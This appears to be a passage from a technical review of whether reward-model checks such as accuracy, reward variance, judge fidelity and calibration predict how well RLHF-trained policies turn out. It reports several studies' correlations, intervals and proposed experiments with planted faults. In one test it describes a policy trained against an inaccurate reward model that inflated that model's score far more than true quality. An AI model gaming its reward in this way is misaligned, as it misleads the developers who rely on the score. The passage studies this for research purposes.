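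Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can still have very low variance, so it can train the policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The inaccurate model can be faster if it gives a very high score to a response that happens to be good. The proof comparing the two models treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each response, unlike a real language model.

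The experiments used real language models but no human raters. Scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the true quality of each response. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. It was perfectly accurate, but even after the researchers put all the models on a common scale, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

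They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each of the six reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation with the gain than either alone, at 0.94. In the first few passes, some of the imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did, although true quality levelled off sooner with them.

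The negative figure for accuracy is largely due to the artificial model. The five trained reward models ranked in the same order by accuracy on the policy's responses as by variance. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model, but not that this happens often. In a further test with four public reward models, the best one to train against varied with the policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and training against it raised its own score much more than true quality.

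A developer can measure reward variance without any labels, by scoring a few responses to each training prompt. This check is worth doing before reinforcement learning, though high variance is not evidence that the scores are right. Reward variance matters much less for best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking of the responses.

Reward variance also shows why correcting overconfidence may not improve training. Dividing model A's scores by 3.5, the correction from the first section, would reduce its reward variance by a factor of about 12. A developer who normalises scores before training would undo this change. Without normalisation, the division has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty τ by 3.5.

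### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some language-model judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and those reasons can be checked too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with each of two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

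A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, when a user's presentation has gone badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and matching reasons.

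Only seven judges were used to train policies: Qwen3 models of two sizes, two further-trained versions of each, and RRM-32B. Across these judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policy's average result, and fidelity correlated at 0.95. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the correlations to about 0.81 and 0.90, so most of the contrast comes from that one judge. A check should predict when a policy will collapse, but a single collapse can't show how reliably the fidelity score would predict others.

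In one of the other comparisons, the model with lower fidelity produced a slightly better policy. Further training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with this version scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the one trained with the original.

Language models were also involved at almost every stage. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviewers' comments for HelpSteer3, and decided whether a judge's reasons matched those explanations. People checked 53 of these decisions and mostly agreed. Two of the seven judges had been trained with rewards for matching such explanations. The best policy's average over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 61.7, but all of the gain came from three conversation tests that language models grade. Its results in mathematics, science, coding and precise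 instruction-following fell slightly.

The fidelity score also relies on the judge's written reasons, which may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. A scalar reward model gives no reasons, so the nearest equivalent is to look for signs of wrong reasons in its residuals or in how its scores change when answers are rewritten.

### From a correlation to a single reward model

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how little a comparison of six reward models can establish. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses, each tied to a particular user. Both responses are generally good, but one ignores what that user cares about. The paper compares the six models' ranking on the benchmark with how well they performed when used to select from 16 responses and to train a small policy. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training,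 higher than for two earlier sets of personalised preferences.

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. But a random ordering of the six models would match the results at least as well as the ranking by accuracy does 33% of the time for selection and 25% of the time for training. The policy trained with the least accurate model was the second best. They defend their rankings by citing the narrow intervals around each model's accuracy, which rest on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. More pairs make each accuracy estimate more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

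The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the main correlations, calculated as if the reward models in each study were independent. Many of the models share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Study | Check | Use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human choices | DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
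| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score, top row only | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity score | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
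| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the best-of-16 result is at all precise. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reward models gives better results 84% of the time, compared with 75% for a correlation of 0.71.

A developer with one reward model instead needs to know whether training against it will help at all. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, four of the nine trained systems were rated no higher than the untrained one. The third most accurate reward model produced one of these four, while the second least accurate produced a system rated 22 points above the untrained one. No accuracy threshold would therefore have separated the reward models that helped from those that didn't.

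The choice of judge also matters. Razin and colleagues used another reward model, and Ma and colleagues used a language model that was given a list of what each user wanted. The language model agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy because people had rated one response nearly 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the other about 1.5. A small policy's outputs probably differ much less, so the judge may be less reliable on them.

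People's votes are better evidence, but Frick and colleagues took both the accuracy labels and the final ratings from visitors to the same website. If those visitors like long or heavily formatted answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly will appear more accurate, and the system trained with it will get higher ratings. This raises the correlation even if the answers are no better in substance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with metrics based on human choices fell slightly, while those with metrics based on correctness didn't change.

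### Testing calibration and residual checks

None of the five studies reports how calibration error on individual pairs, a pattern in the residuals or a goodness-of-fit statistic relates to the quality of trained policies. Among their benchmarks, RewardBench 2 comes closest, with a set of 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score on this set depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues found that this part of the benchmark was less closely related to best-of-16 results than most other parts were, possibly because none of their tests called for the same skill.

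Frick and colleagues' tables allow two rough calculations. The first is the correlation between the reward models' Brier scores and the final ratings, which is −0.06. These scores measure confidence in the ranking of 20 chatbots, so they have little bearing on the calibration of score margins. The second calculation uses accuracy on pairs in which people chose the shorter response, which is a crude check for length bias. A rule that favours the longer response agrees with people on 59.8% of all pairs, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieve, but on only 6.1% of the pairs in this check. The correlation between accuracy on these pairs and the ratings is −0.36, with an interval from −0.83 to 0.40, so it is no evidence that passing such a check leads to a better system. It isn't good evidence against the check either, since the voters may themselves have rewarded length.

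A proper experiment would use reward models with known faults. Researchers could train a series of reward models from one dataset and one language model, varying one fault at a time. They might flip some labels in favour of longer responses, multiply all scores by a constant, or add preferences that form cycles, each in several sizes. They would set the tolerances first, then run every check before training any policy. Next, they would train policies against each reward model with more than one random seed, and compare them at the same divergence rather than at their best checkpoints. People who had not labelled the training data would judge the outputs, and some prompts would have known answers.

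Such an experiment could test two predictions from the earlier sections. First, multiplying the scores by a constant should raise the calibration error without affecting best-of-n, or reinforcement learning with normalised scores. Second, a residual for a specific feature should predict how common that feature becomes. In the example from the residual analysis, the reward model overrated lists by 0.36 in the margin. With τ = 0.1, this should multiply the odds of a list by e^3.6, or about 37, compared with training on corrected scores. If 20% of responses would otherwise contain a list, about 90% should contain one. Counting lists is enough to test this prediction, so it doesn't require a judge.

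The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Researchers need about 29 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a check and the outcome, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the reward models that pass a check produce a worse policy, they need to test 29 that pass and find that none does. Distinguishing a policy that wins 53% of comparisons with its starting point from one that wins 50% takes about 2,200 votes. For 29 policies that is about 64,000, more than five times as many as Frick and colleagues collected.

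Researchers could reduce the work by starting with best-of-n, which needs no policy training, and by using a strong reward model in place of people, as Razin and colleagues did. With that model as the standard, they would know the exact size of each planted fault. They could then reserve the human votes for the checks that had predicted the strong model's scores, and for the cases where a reward model passed every check and its policy still got worse.
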